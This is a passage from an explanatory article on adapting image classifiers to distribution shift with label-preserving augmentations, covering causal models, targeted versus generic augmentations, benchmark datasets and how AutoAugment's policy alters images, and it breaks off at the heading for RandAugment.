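# Adapting image models to distribution shift with semantically invariant augmentations, and how to choose the augmentations

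## What it means to adapt an image model with altered copies of its inputs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers build one by training a neural network on many pictures that people have labelled. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels mostly match the human ones. Test-time adaptation continues to correct the network while people are using it, based only on the new, unlabelled pictures. Some methods make altered copies of each new picture, for example by recolouring or slightly tilting it, and base the correction on how the network's output changes across the copies.

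A finished classifier may need correcting when it is used on images unlike its training data, such as drawings. ImageNet, a standard training set for image classifiers, holds photographs in 1,000 classes such as lighthouse and strawberry. Its makers told their annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered paintings, cartoons, embroidery and toys that depict 200 of the same classes. ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. People, by contrast, can recognise scenes in line drawings about as fast and as accurately as in photographs.

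Researchers call such a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on a distribution shift. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it formally. The training examples, each an image x with its label y, come from a source distribution p_S(x, y), and the examples in use come from a different target distribution p_T(x, y). This definition covers changes in the images, such as drawings in place of photographs, and changes in how often each class appears, as at a clinic where tumours are rarer. Real shifts often combine the two.

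### From a picture to a label

*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier into two parts, which makes it easier to say where a given method intervenes. The feature extractor turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers) called the representation. The final layer holds one vector of the same length for each class, called the class prototype. To score a class, the network takes the dot product of the representation and the prototype, which means it multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. This score is called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The network outputs the class with the highest score, which also has the highest probability.

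This invented example has two classes and vectors of only two numbers, where real networks use hundreds. Let the prototype for lighthouse be (1, 1) and the prototype for castle (0, 2), and suppose the feature extractor turns a photograph of a lighthouse into (2, 1). The lighthouse score is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3, and the castle score is 2×0 + 1×2 = 2. Softmax gives lighthouse 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73%, and castle 27%. Now suppose the feature extractor turns a cartoon of the same lighthouse into (1, 2). The scores become 3 for lighthouse and 4 for castle, the percentages swap, and the model predicts castle.

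The model's parameters are the same for both pictures, but it maps the cartoon to a different part of representation space, where prototypes fitted to photographs work poorly. Published methods try to correct this by retuning the feature extractor, editing the representation, moving the prototypes or adjusting the final probabilities.

### Three uses for altered copies

An augmentation automatically alters an image to produce a new copy, such as by rotating it, changing its contrast or shifting its colours. AutoAugment and RandAugment, two recipes common in this literature, chain several such operations together. For adaptation, a useful augmentation preserves the features that determine the label (the causal features) and varies those that merely tend to accompany it (the non-causal features). Researchers use the copies in three ways, which differ sharply in what they require.

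The oldest approach is to add altered copies to the training set, each with the label of its original, so that the network learns to give the same answer for the original and its copies. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) study this approach in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, where the training objective is the ordinary one of average error on the augmented, labelled data. The approach requires labels, the training data and control over the training run. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) point out in *MEMO* that these requirements can be infeasible to meet when the data are private or the computation is heavy. Such training also uses no information from the test images.

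Averaging needs much less, only one unlabelled test image. The user makes several altered copies of the image, runs the network on each, and averages the resulting probabilities. If three copies of the lighthouse cartoon give lighthouse 27%, 60% and 75%, the average is 54% and the prediction changes to the correct class. The network itself doesn't change, so nothing carries over to the next image.

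Adaptation proper also works without labels or training data, but it changes something inside the classifier, either its parameters or the vectors that it compares. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) describes the setting: someone has trained a model on labelled data, the test data may follow a different distribution, and collecting new labels or retraining would cost too much time and money. Depending on the method, the unlabelled images arrive singly, in batches or as a long stream. (The abbreviation TTA is a trap for readers. Zhang and colleagues use it for test-time augmentation, meaning averaging, and Liu and colleagues use it for test-time adaptation.)

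*When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) distinguishes test-time adaptation from two related techniques that require more. Test-time training needs the training data, because it gives the network a second, label-free task during its original training, such as working out how far an image has been rotated, and later uses that task to adapt the network to test images. Source-free domain adaptation doesn't need the training data, but it trains on the unlabelled target images in a separate phase before the model makes its predictions.

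### With gradients and without

Ordinary training computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Backpropagation then calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and the algorithm moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Without labels, there are no correct answers to compare the outputs with, so gradient-based adaptation needs a substitute loss.

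Most methods minimise entropy, which is low when one class holds nearly all the probability and high when the classes share it. A split of 73% and 27% has an entropy of 0.58, while a split of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Lowering the entropy raises the probability of the class that the network already ranks highest, whether or not that class is right. The cartoon classified as 73% castle has the same entropy as the photograph classified as 73% lighthouse, and a gradient step on the cartoon alone would push it further towards castle. This is the core of Liu and colleagues' objection to methods that learn from the model's own predictions.

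Altered copies can supply a better signal for adaptation. In MEMO, Zhang and colleagues' method, the loss is the entropy of the average prediction over the copies. If a network is certain that one copy shows a lighthouse and that another shows a castle, the entropy is zero on each copy, but the average prediction is an even split, so the loss is high. The gradient step therefore pushes the network to make confident predictions that agree across the copies.

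Another weakness of entropy is that a useless network can minimise it by predicting the same class for every image with full confidence. Partly for this reason, many methods restrict which parameters the gradient step can change. Tent updates only the scaling and shifting parameters in the network's normalisation layers, which keep the size of its internal signals in a steady range. MEMO, by contrast, updates every parameter.

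Gradient-free adaptation uses only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the network from image to output, and does arithmetic on the results. Some of these methods recompute the prototypes from confident test images, and others adjust the output probabilities. Causal trimming (TACT), a gradient-free method from Liu and colleagues, removes from the representation and the prototypes the directions along which the copies of an image vary most. Their hybrid, TACT-adapt, uses the trimmed prediction as a stand-in label and updates the model by gradients. Gradient-free methods can still require a lot of computation, because every copy needs a forward pass. A method that makes 128 copies, a number within the range that Liu and colleagues tried, must process 129 images to label one.

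Methods also differ in whether corrections carry over from one test image to the next. MEMO treats each test image independently. Online methods let changes accumulate over the stream, and causal trimming does this mildly by keeping a running average of its trimmed prototypes. Later images then benefit from earlier ones, but mistakes also accumulate, a risk that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* calls drift.

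### The four test sets

Liu and colleagues evaluate on five test sets. One consists of written comments, and the other four are images or become images:

| Test set | Size | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions of objects | 200 classes | accuracy |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 newly collected photographs | 1,000 classes | accuracy |
| Camelyon17 | 85,054 tissue patches | tumour or normal | accuracy |
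| Birdcalls | 724 audio clips, as spectrograms | 31 bird species or no bird | macro F1 |

Accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly. The adaptation itself uses only the images. The correct labels are used to compute accuracy and, in these experiments, to choose each method's settings.

For both ImageNet sets, Liu and colleagues start from a published vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. This network was originally trained on ImageNet with AutoAugment, so the same augmentations can be used again at test time. For Camelyon17 and Birdcalls, they trained a network of the same design themselves.

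ImageNet-R is the collection of renditions from the opening example. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with queries that paired a class with a style. Crowd workers kept the true matches, and graduate students checked what remained. The team left out some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly because classes such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers are too alike to tell apart in a drawing, and they wanted wrong answers to be clear mistakes. The shift is in texture and fine image detail, which look very different in a tattoo or a piece of origami than in a photograph.

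The shift in ImageNet-V2 is harder to classify. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure and took ten new photographs per class. They used only Flickr images from a similar upload period to ImageNet's, so that changes in the look of cars or phones would not affect the results, and they mainly suspect that the human selection step caused the shift. Liu and colleagues' label for it, a natural temporal shift, is therefore doubtful, since they base it on the collection having taken place years after the original.

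Crowd workers look at a grid of candidate images and mark those that show the class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who mark it. Recht and colleagues built three versions of a new ImageNet test set from the same pool, all correctly labelled. Classifiers scored about 12 points below their original accuracy on the version that matched ImageNet's selection frequencies, and about 2 points above it on the version made of the images that workers picked most often. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) attributes part of the drop to the matching, because measured selection frequencies are noisy estimates and matching on them can bias the new set. Whatever the causes, the images in the matched version are ordinary photographs that are harder for classifiers.

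Camelyon17 is part of *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in real applications. It consists of 96 by 96 pixel patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, each labelled by whether its central region contains any tumour. The training patches come from three Dutch hospitals and the test patches from another, chosen because its slides looked the most different. The shift comes mainly from differences in how laboratories stain tissue to make cells visible, though scanners and patients also differ. Half the test patches show tumour, so accuracy is a fair metric and random guessing scores 50%.

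Gao and colleagues built Birdcalls from field recordings made in the north-eastern United States, Hawaii and the south-western Amazon. The classifier receives each five-second clip as a Mel spectrogram, an image with time on one axis, pitch on the other and loudness shown by colour. Changing the image's colours therefore imitates a change in the microphone's gain, its volume setting. The training clips come from nine microphones and the test clips from three others, with different gain, background sounds and mix of birds. For both Birdcalls and Camelyon17, the builders checked that the test examples are not inherently harder by showing that models did far better on them after training on some data from the new microphones or the new hospital.

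The species in Birdcalls are unevenly represented, so a classifier can have high accuracy while ignoring the rare ones. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight by taking the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of clips the classifier labelled as that species that really are that species) and recall (the fraction of that species' clips that the classifier found). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Suppose 90 of 100 clips are of one species and 10 are of another, and a classifier always outputs the common species. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for the common species and 0 for the rare one, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

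## Which parts of an image may change and which must stay

Changing the colours in a photograph doesn't stop a lighthouse from being recognisable as a lighthouse, but it can make a bird look like a different species. Choosing an augmentation therefore means assuming which features determine the label. Researchers usually state this assumption as a causal model, which describes the factors that produce the image and those that determine the label.

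### A model with two groups of factors

Liu and colleagues assume that two groups of factors produce every image X. The causal factors, X_C, determine the label Y. The non-causal factors, X_NC, affect how the image looks but not the label. For a picture of a lighthouse, X_C would include the tower and the lamp room, while X_NC would include the weather, the camera and the drawing style.

In their model, only P(X_NC) shifts between training and use. P(Y | X_C), the probability of each label given the causal factors, stays constant, and so does P(X_C), which describes how often each kind of content appears. The joint distribution of causal factors and labels is the product of these two, so it is constant too. A classifier whose output depends on X_C alone therefore has the same error rate before and after the shift. If a classifier also relies on X_NC, its error rate can rise, because a shift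 can make the conditions in which it errs more common.

Nobody observes X_C or X_NC directly, but comparing copies of one image can separate their effects, and causal trimming relies on this comparison. Suppose the network's representation is a sum, z = a(X_C) + b(X_NC), which is close to the assumption of Liu and colleagues that each concept corresponds to a direction in representation space. If two copies have the same X_C but different X_NC, subtracting one representation from the other cancels a(X_C) and leaves only the difference between the two b terms, which comes from non-causal factors. Both copies also have the same correct label, so if the class scores favour lighthouse on one copy and castle on the other, the network is responding to something it should ignore.

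The cancellation fails if the alteration changes X_C as well. The difference then contains a causal part, and a method that removes the difference discards useful information. For example, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their general-purpose augmentations change colour, which helps people and networks recognise a strawberry. The copies also reveal only the non-causal factors that the alteration varies, so recolouring a photograph doesn't show how much the network relies on the scenery behind the object.

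The assumption that P(X_C) stays constant is doubtful for the test sets. In Birdcalls the mix of species shifts, so the distribution of labels changes, and under the model of Liu and colleagues that can happen only if P(X_C) changes. Camelyon17 has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues report that most patients at two of the three training hospitals had earlier-stage breast cancer, while nearly half at the third had later-stage cancer, and the stage is correlated with how the tumours look. The cancellation still works, because it applies to one image at a time and doesn't depend on P(X_C). But a shift in P(X_C) undermines the guarantee of a constant error rate, since a classifier that applies the right rule will still score lower if hard cases become more common.

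Methods that compare data sources depend more heavily on this assumption. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the label is 1 whenever the causal feature is at least zero. A second available feature equals the causal feature plus an offset, which is 1 in one training source and 2 in the other. The causal feature is distributed differently in the two sources, which hides the offset, and a threshold of 1.5 on the second feature labels every training example correctly. In a new source, the offset is 0 and the causal feature is spread evenly from 0 to 2 among examples with label 1, so the same threshold misses three quarters of them.

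### Augmentation as a simulated experiment

A domain is a source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a country. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) ask how a domain comes to predict a label that it doesn't cause. Their example is a set of photographs of cows on pasture and camels in deserts. The country where a photograph was taken affects both the animal and the landscape, so a network can learn to recognise sand instead of camels. In their diagram, the country is a hidden common cause, the landscape produces image features such as colour, and the animal produces features such as shape.

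In their diagram the label causes the image, whereas in Liu and colleagues' version the causal factors determine the label. In both cases, an augmentation should change what the domain contributes to the image and preserve what goes with the label.

The direct way to break the link between landscape and animal is an intervention, in which someone sets the landscape without regard to the animal, for instance by moving cows into a desert. The country then no longer determines the landscape, and the landscape no longer predicts the animal. Researchers with an existing collection of photographs can't do this, but they can randomly change the colours. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows on green ground and 90% of the camels on yellow. A classifier that uses only ground colour is right 90% of the time. If half of the training copies get a random ground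 colour, its accuracy across all the copies falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. If all of them do, it falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and training no longer favours using ground colour. The texture of sand remains in the images, though, and can still predict the animal.

Ilse and colleagues state the condition under which this imitation is exact. Write h_d for the features that the domain produces, h_y for those that the label produces, and f for the process that combines them into an image. For each alteration aug there must be an intervention do(h_d) such that

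aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

Altering the finished photograph must give the same result as altering the scene and then photographing it, a condition they call intervention-augmentation equivariance. They concede that users usually cannot check whether it holds. An alteration may change only some of the domain's features, or it may damage the label's features as well. They argue that such an imperfect alteration can still help if weakening the false link benefits the network more than the damage hurts it, and they base their procedure for selecting augmentations on that idea.

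Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, define an alteration as label-preserving if it produces an image that could have arisen from the same case under a different value of the spurious factors, which are associated with the label but don't cause it. Their example is a network that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic damage at 11 clinics in Thailand, where room lighting, camera wear and the use of eye drops vary. Changing the brightness of a photograph is label-preserving because different lighting would have produced the same picture, but changing the number of broken blood vessels is not.

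Augmentation provably yields the best predictor among those unaffected by the spurious factors if two conditions hold. The first is that the alterations cover every possible value of those factors. The second is that either training forces the network to give an image and its altered copies the same representation, or no part of the image depends jointly on the spurious factors and the label. In practice, no list of alterations covers every value. Even a perfectly invariant predictor may not be accurate everywhere. When the label produces the image, as disease does in the retina example, the error can still grow if the disease becomes more or less common.

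### When an alteration can't hurt

In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) ask what a user gains from alterations that leave the outcome unchanged but may or may not change the spurious features. Let f be the true function from input to outcome. An alteration g is outcome-invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x, so the original label is still correct for the altered input. The augmented data then have the same distribution as data from an experiment that applied g while generating the inputs. Such an experiment is a "soft" intervention because it modifies the process that generates the inputs without replacing it.

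For a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, Akbar and colleagues prove that training on the augmented data never gives a worse estimate of f than plain training. They measure error as the squared distance between the learned function and f, weighted by how much the inputs vary in each direction. The two errors are equal exactly when the alteration moves inputs only at right angles to the direction in which the hidden common cause has linked input and outcome. An outcome-invariant alteration is therefore safe, but it helps only if it also changes some of the spurious features. A user who doesn't know which features are spurious can apply every outcome-invariant alteration available, hoping that some will change the spurious ones, which Akbar and colleagues compare to carpet bombing.

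In one experiment, Akbar and colleagues controlled the hidden cause themselves. A laptop screen shows images of 3 by 3 pixels, a webcam records them, and a photodiode measures the light as a voltage. Two hidden lights, one affecting the webcam and the other the photodiode, share the same control. Adding random noise to the recorded images brought the estimate closer to the true relation than plain training did. They also used coloured handwritten digits whose colours go with the labels in training and against them in the test, and small changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position gave substantial gains. These results support the theory only for small alterations. The theorem assumes that the outcome is exactly invariant, and Akbar and colleagues leave approximate or violated invariance to future work. Changing a strawberry's colour is one such case, because colour is part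 of what identifies it.

### Backgrounds that predict the label

Every account so far has sorted image content into two categories. Gao and colleagues use four, based on whether a feature varies between domains and whether it predicts the label in unseen domains. Their main example is iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from fixed camera traps in which the task is to identify the animal.

| Feature | Varies between domains | Predicts the label in new domains | Example in iWildCam |
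|---|---|---|---|
| Object | no | yes | the animal |
| Noise | no | no | the direction the animal faces |
| Domain-dependent, predictive | yes | yes | savanna or rainforest |
| Domain-dependent, spurious | yes | no | two trees or three |

Habitat rules out many species, even at new camera locations, although it doesn't define an animal's species. For example, wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala. Habitat matters most when the animal is blurred or partly hidden. In Birdcalls, background insect sounds also help narrow down the species, while the microphone's gain is a spurious feature.

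Augmentations fall into three kinds, depending on which features they change. A generic augmentation, such as a horizontal flip, varies only noise. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that differs between domains, whether or not it is predictive of the label. A targeted augmentation randomises the spurious domain-dependent features and preserves the predictive ones.

Gao and colleagues compare the three in a linear model with a numerical outcome. Each domain has predictive attributes, such as its habitat, and spurious attributes, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance τ². Images from a domain show these attributes with added noise of variance σ², and the ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how much domains differ relative to that noise. The outcome depends on the object and on the predictive attributes, which have weights β_robust. New domains come from the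 same population as the training domains.

The difficulty in this model is having too few domains, and more images from the same domains don't help. If the only two savanna cameras happen to have a fence post in view, the post predicts savanna animals perfectly in training. A third savanna camera without a post would reveal the coincidence, but ten thousand more photographs from the first two would not. Let D be the number of training domains, p_robust and p_spu the numbers of predictive and spurious dimensions, and p_dom their sum. The theorems assume unlimited images per domain and concern the excess error, which is the expected squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model.

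All three results contain the factor S = τ²‖β_robust‖² × γ²/(1 + γ²), where τ²‖β_robust‖² is the variation in the outcome that comes from the predictive attributes. For example, if that variation is 1, γ² = 10, p_robust = 5, p_spu = 500 and D = 200, then S = 10/11 ≈ 0.909 and p_dom = 505.

| Training | Excess error on new domains | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, or generic (Theorem 1), if D < p_dom | at least S × (1 − D/p_dom) | at least 0.549 |
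| Targeted (Theorem 2) | at most S × (1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) log(4Dp_robust) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)) | at most about 0.063 |
| Domain-invariant (Theorem 4) | exactly S | 0.909 |

Theorem 1 has a geometric explanation. Two hundred domains can cover at most 200 of the 505 directions in which domains differ. On average, 305/505, or 60.4%, of the squared length of the correct weights lies in directions the training domains don't cover, where the network's weights are zero. Multiplying 0.604 by 0.909 gives 0.549. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound, because flipping photographs adds variety within each domain but no new domains.

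With targeted augmentation, the 500 spurious dimensions carry no information about the outcome, and the network stops using them. It then needs to learn only 5 domain-dependent weights from 200 domains. In Theorem 2, r can be any number between 0 and 1. A larger r gives a tighter bound but requires more domains, and r = 0.2 requires at least 180 in this example. The logarithm of 4 × 200 × 5 is 8.29, so the fraction is 2 × 7 × 8.29 / (200 × 3²) = 0.0645. Adding 1/200 and multiplying by 0.909 gives 0.063.

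Domain-invariant augmentation leaves the network without access to habitat. Its excess error is all of S, or 0.909, and adding more domains doesn't reduce it. The best possible model has an error of 1/11, or 0.091, on top of the randomness in the outcome itself, because it sees the habitat only through noise. The two errors add up to exactly 1, so the network misses all of the variation that the habitats cause.

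Gao and colleagues also prove in Theorem 3 that targeted augmentation has a lower expected error than plain training for a certain range of D, which is 240 to 311 domains with the numbers above. The two bounds in the table already establish an advantage at 200 domains, so the actual range is wider than the theorem guarantees, as the paper's simulations also show.

The simulations use the same γ² and dimensions but limited data. With 100,000 examples in total, the results follow the theorems. With 5,000, generic augmentation does reduce the error, because it stops the network from memorising individual images. Domain-invariant augmentation also beats plain training at this size when there are few domains. The worst choice of augmentation therefore depends on the amount of data.

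### Real photographs, slides and recordings

Gao and colleagues designed one targeted augmentation per dataset. For iWildCam, they cut out the animal and paste it onto a background from another training camera that has recorded the same species. For Camelyon17, they vary the intensity of the two tissue stains, hematoxylin and eosin. For Birdcalls, they paste a call into another recording from the same geographic region and then shift the spectrogram's colours. They compared these augmentations with other methods, including RandAugment and several techniques that train networks to ignore domains. This table gives the scores on new domains, with macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

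| Dataset and score | Best competing method | Targeted | Same, but habitat also randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 33.3 | 36.5 | 34.7 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 75.3 | 90.5 | no such experiment |
| Birdcalls, macro F1 | 31.8 | 37.8 | 33.7 |

The last column comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its contribution. Gao and colleagues placed the animal on a background from any training camera, or the call in a recording from any region. This lowered the score by 1.8 points in iWildCam and 4.1 in Birdcalls. Plain training scored 30.2 and 27.8, so preserving habitat accounts for about 30% of the total gain in iWildCam and 40% in Birdcalls. Randomising everything still clearly beat plain training, as in the simulations with few examples. The iWildCam experiment doesn't isolate habitat perfectly, because cameras that have recorded the same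 species may also share other things, such as the time of day when animals pass.

Gao and colleagues (2023) obtained these results by training with labels, not by adapting the network during use. The gains were smaller when they started from a stronger network. With a large version of CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with captions, the stain augmentation raised Camelyon17 accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%, and the pasting augmentation raised iWildCam's macro F1 from 43.5 to 45.5.

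Later methods have passed the 2023 scores without augmentations designed by experts. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 36.8 on iWildCam, 96.4 on Camelyon17 and 40.7 on Birdcalls, though it also uses unlabelled images from the new domains, so the scores are not directly comparable. The method splits each image into waves of different frequencies and replaces part of their amplitudes, which carry much of the style, with amplitudes from an image in another domain. It keeps the phases, which carry much of the layout. It uses the network's gradients to set how much to replace at each frequency, then blends in a little of the other image pixel by pixel to restore detail.

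In their ablation, pixel blending alone lowered Camelyon17 accuracy to 69.8%, from 91.4% with the same training recipe and no augmentation. Averaging two tissue patches superimposes their cells, which damages causal content because cell shape is evidence of a tumour. Blending alone also lowered the iWildCam score by about two points but raised the Birdcalls score by about the same amount.

*Connect Later* (2024) turns the approach of Gao and colleagues into a general recipe. The designer picks a feature that differs greatly between the training data and the new data, estimates its distribution in the new data, and changes each training example to have a value drawn from that estimate. This requires some knowledge of the new domains, which a developer preparing for unknown conditions may lack.

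### Whether to discard everything non-causal

The two-factor model of Liu and colleagues appears to conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues. Under the model, a rainforest behind an animal belongs to X_NC, and a good classifier should ignore it. But in the 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, classifiers did better when training preserved the connection between animal and habitat.

Part of the conflict disappears when the object is hard to see. In the two-factor model, the background adds nothing for a classifier that has access to X_C. But a blurred photograph reveals X_C only partly, so any factor correlated with X_C helps to infer it. Suppose that the blurred shape alone makes a cow 60% likely and a camel 40%, and that, as before, 90% of camels and 10% of cows stand on sand. If the photograph shows sand, the probability of a camel is 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 86%.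 A classifier that ignores the background would predict cow and be wrong on most such photographs.

In a place where the habits are reversed, with 10% of camels and 90% of cows on sand, the same calculation gives only a 7% chance that an animal on sand is a camel. A classifier that learned to predict "camel" from sand is then wrong on 93% of the photographs taken on sand. So the usefulness of a non-causal feature depends on whether its link with the label holds in the new data. Gao and colleagues study new domains from the same population as the old ones, and measure the average error. Ilse and colleagues and Akbar and colleagues want predictions that stay correct under an intervention, such as putting a cow in a desert.

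This also reconciles two theorems that seem to contradict each other. Akbar and colleagues prove that outcome-invariant augmentation, which in their sense can include swapping backgrounds, never increases the distance from the true causal function. Theorem 4 of Gao and colleagues shows that randomising habitat can lower accuracy on the next camera. Both can hold because a network that discards habitat may learn the causal relation better and still be wrong more often on that camera.

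Liu and colleagues changed less in their experiments than their model allows. As Gao and colleagues recommend, they varied the spectrogram's colours for Birdcalls and the stain for Camelyon17. These copies keep their background sounds and tissue structure, so the directions that trimming removes should mostly relate to gain and stain. Good scores with such copies are therefore not evidence that habitat can be discarded. A direct test would run causal trimming on Birdcalls twice, first with copies that place each call in recordings from the same region, then with copies that place it in recordings from any region. If habitat matters as much during adaptation as it did in training, the first run should score higher.

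The case for discarding backgrounds is stronger for ImageNet-R, because a tattoo or origami figure of an animal usually appears without the animal's habitat, and the figure's surroundings are little help in identifying the species.

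## What AutoAugment and RandAugment do to an image

Liu and colleagues could imitate a known cause of the shift in Birdcalls and Camelyon17, but they treated the cause as unknown for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. For those two datasets, they used the general-purpose recipes AutoAugment and RandAugment (which they call "RandomAugment"). Both recipes were designed to raise accuracy on unshifted test images, and neither includes a check that an altered copy still shows its original class.

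### The operations and the labels they can break

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) uses every function in PIL, a Python image library, that turns one image into another, plus Cutout and SamplePairing from earlier research, for a total of 16 operations. Most operations have a strength, and the strength ranges below apply to images 331 pixels wide. Several operations work directly on the three numbers from 0 to 255 that store each pixel's red, green and blue.

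| What changes | Operations | A task in which the correct label would change |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and tone | Color, Contrast and Brightness (a factor from 0.1 to 1.9, where 1 is the original); AutoContrast (stretches the tones to full black and white); Equalize (spreads the tones evenly); Invert (makes a negative); Solarize (inverts only pixels above a threshold); Posterize (keeps 16 to 256 levels per colour) | Judging whether a strawberry is ripe |
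| Position and angle | Rotate (up to 30° either way); ShearX and ShearY (slant by up to 0.3); TranslateX and TranslateY (shift by up to 150 pixels) | Reading a clock without numerals, where a 30° turn makes 12:00 look like 1:05 |
| Fine detail | Sharpness (0.1 is blurred, 1 the original, 1.9 sharper) | Finding hairline fractures in X-rays |
| Missing regions | Cutout (a grey square up to 60 pixels wide) | Detecting a small tumour that the square could cover |
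| Content from another image | SamplePairing (adds up to 40% of a second image but keeps the first label) | Deciding whether a photograph contains any animal |

Rotation is the standard example of a risky operation for digits, because half a turn changes a 6 into a 9. The 30° limit prevents that error. Shifting an image is a less obvious risk. The label of a Camelyon17 patch depends only on its central region, so a shift can move a tumour from the edge into the centre and change the correct label from normal to tumour. RandAugment includes such shifts, yet Liu and colleagues measured gains from it on Camelyon17, which suggests that their method tolerates some copies whose correct label has changed.

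The same operation can be harmless in one task and damaging in another. When Cubuk and colleagues searched for good combinations on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the search often chose Invert. A white 7 on black is still a 7 after its colors are inverted, because only the contrast with the background matters. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, good combinations almost never included Invert.

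Cutout, which covers part of an image with a grey square, raised one network's error from 13.2% to 32.5% when the network had only 1,000 house numbers to train on. With about 600,000 training images, it lowered the same network's error from 1.5% to 1.3%. The square can hide the part of an 8 that distinguishes it from a 3, but this can't be the whole reason for the higher error on the small set, because Cutout reduced error on the large one.

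Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested the operations one at a time. They trained networks on six labelled datasets, randomly applying either the chosen operation or nothing to each image, and tested them under conditions absent from training, such as new object colours or a new hospital. No operation gave a strong gain on every dataset. Invert helped on two sets of computer-drawn shapes and hurt on iWildCam's animal photographs, while Color helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17. An operation can hurt even when it doesn't change any label, and Wiles and colleagues suggest this is because the network wastes capacity learning to ignore variation that the new data don't contain.

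### How AutoAugment finds its combinations

AutoAugment's basic unit is the sub-policy, a pair of operations in a fixed order. Each operation has a probability of being used and a strength. A policy is a set of sub-policies, and the software picks one at random to apply each time an image comes up in training.

During AutoAugment's search, a policy has five sub-policies, each with two operations. Each operation is one of 16 types, with 10 possible strengths and 11 possible probabilities of being applied (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1), which makes 16 × 10 × 11 = 1,760 options. There are therefore 1,760², or about 3.1 million, possible sub-policies and 1,760¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10³² possible policies.

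Nobody can try them all, so Cubuk and colleagues trained a second network, the controller, to propose good ones. The search repeats these steps:

1. The controller makes 30 choices in sequence: an operation, a probability and a strength for each of the ten slots.
2. A small image classifier, the "child model", trains from scratch on images that the proposed policy has altered.
3. The child model labels a held-out set of unaltered images, and its accuracy is the controller's reward.
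4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the controller so that it becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards.

The controller proposed about 15,000 policies per dataset. The ImageNet search used only 6,000 images from 120 of the 1,000 classes but still took about 15,000 GPU hours, or roughly one hour per policy. Cubuk and colleagues then merged the five best policies into a final one with 25 sub-policies.

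AutoAugment's search uses accuracy on held-out images from the same dataset as its reward, so it favours any alteration that raises that accuracy, whether or not the alteration preserves labels or imitates a plausible shift. The options included SamplePairing, even though it mixes two images under one label.

### The ImageNet policy, applied to one photograph

Other researchers usually skip the search and reuse the published ImageNet policy, as Liu and colleagues do. Cubuk and colleagues showed that this policy transfers well to other datasets. When they trained networks from scratch on five smaller datasets, it reduced the error on each, for example from 6.7% to 4.6% on flowers and from 6.4% to 5.2% on car models.

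Most of the policy's operations change colour or tone. Its 25 sub-policies have 50 slots, and 42 of them hold operations from the first row of the table, including 17 that hold Equalize. Rotate fills six slots, and ShearX and Sharpness fill one each. The policy never shifts an image, covers part of it or blends it with another. Five of the sub-policies are exact repeats of others.

One sub-policy is Rotate with probability 0.8 and strength 8, followed by Color with probability 0.4 and strength 0. Suppose the software draws it for a photograph of a red and white lighthouse. If strengths run evenly from 0 to 10, strength 8 means a turn of 24°, with a random direction. For Color, strength 0 is the bottom of the range, a factor of 0.1, which removes nearly all the colour. The photograph then has four possible outcomes:

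- tilted and almost grey, 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time
- tilted, in full colour, 48%
- upright and almost grey, 8%
- unchanged, 12%

All four versions still show a lighthouse, but the two grey ones lack the colour needed for a task like telling a red lighthouse from a green one.

This policy leaves an image unchanged about 15% of the time, averaged over its 25 sub-policies. This matters for adaptation because about 19 of 128 copies made with this policy alone would be identical to the original and provide no information about how the network responds to alterations.

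### RandAugment and its two numbers

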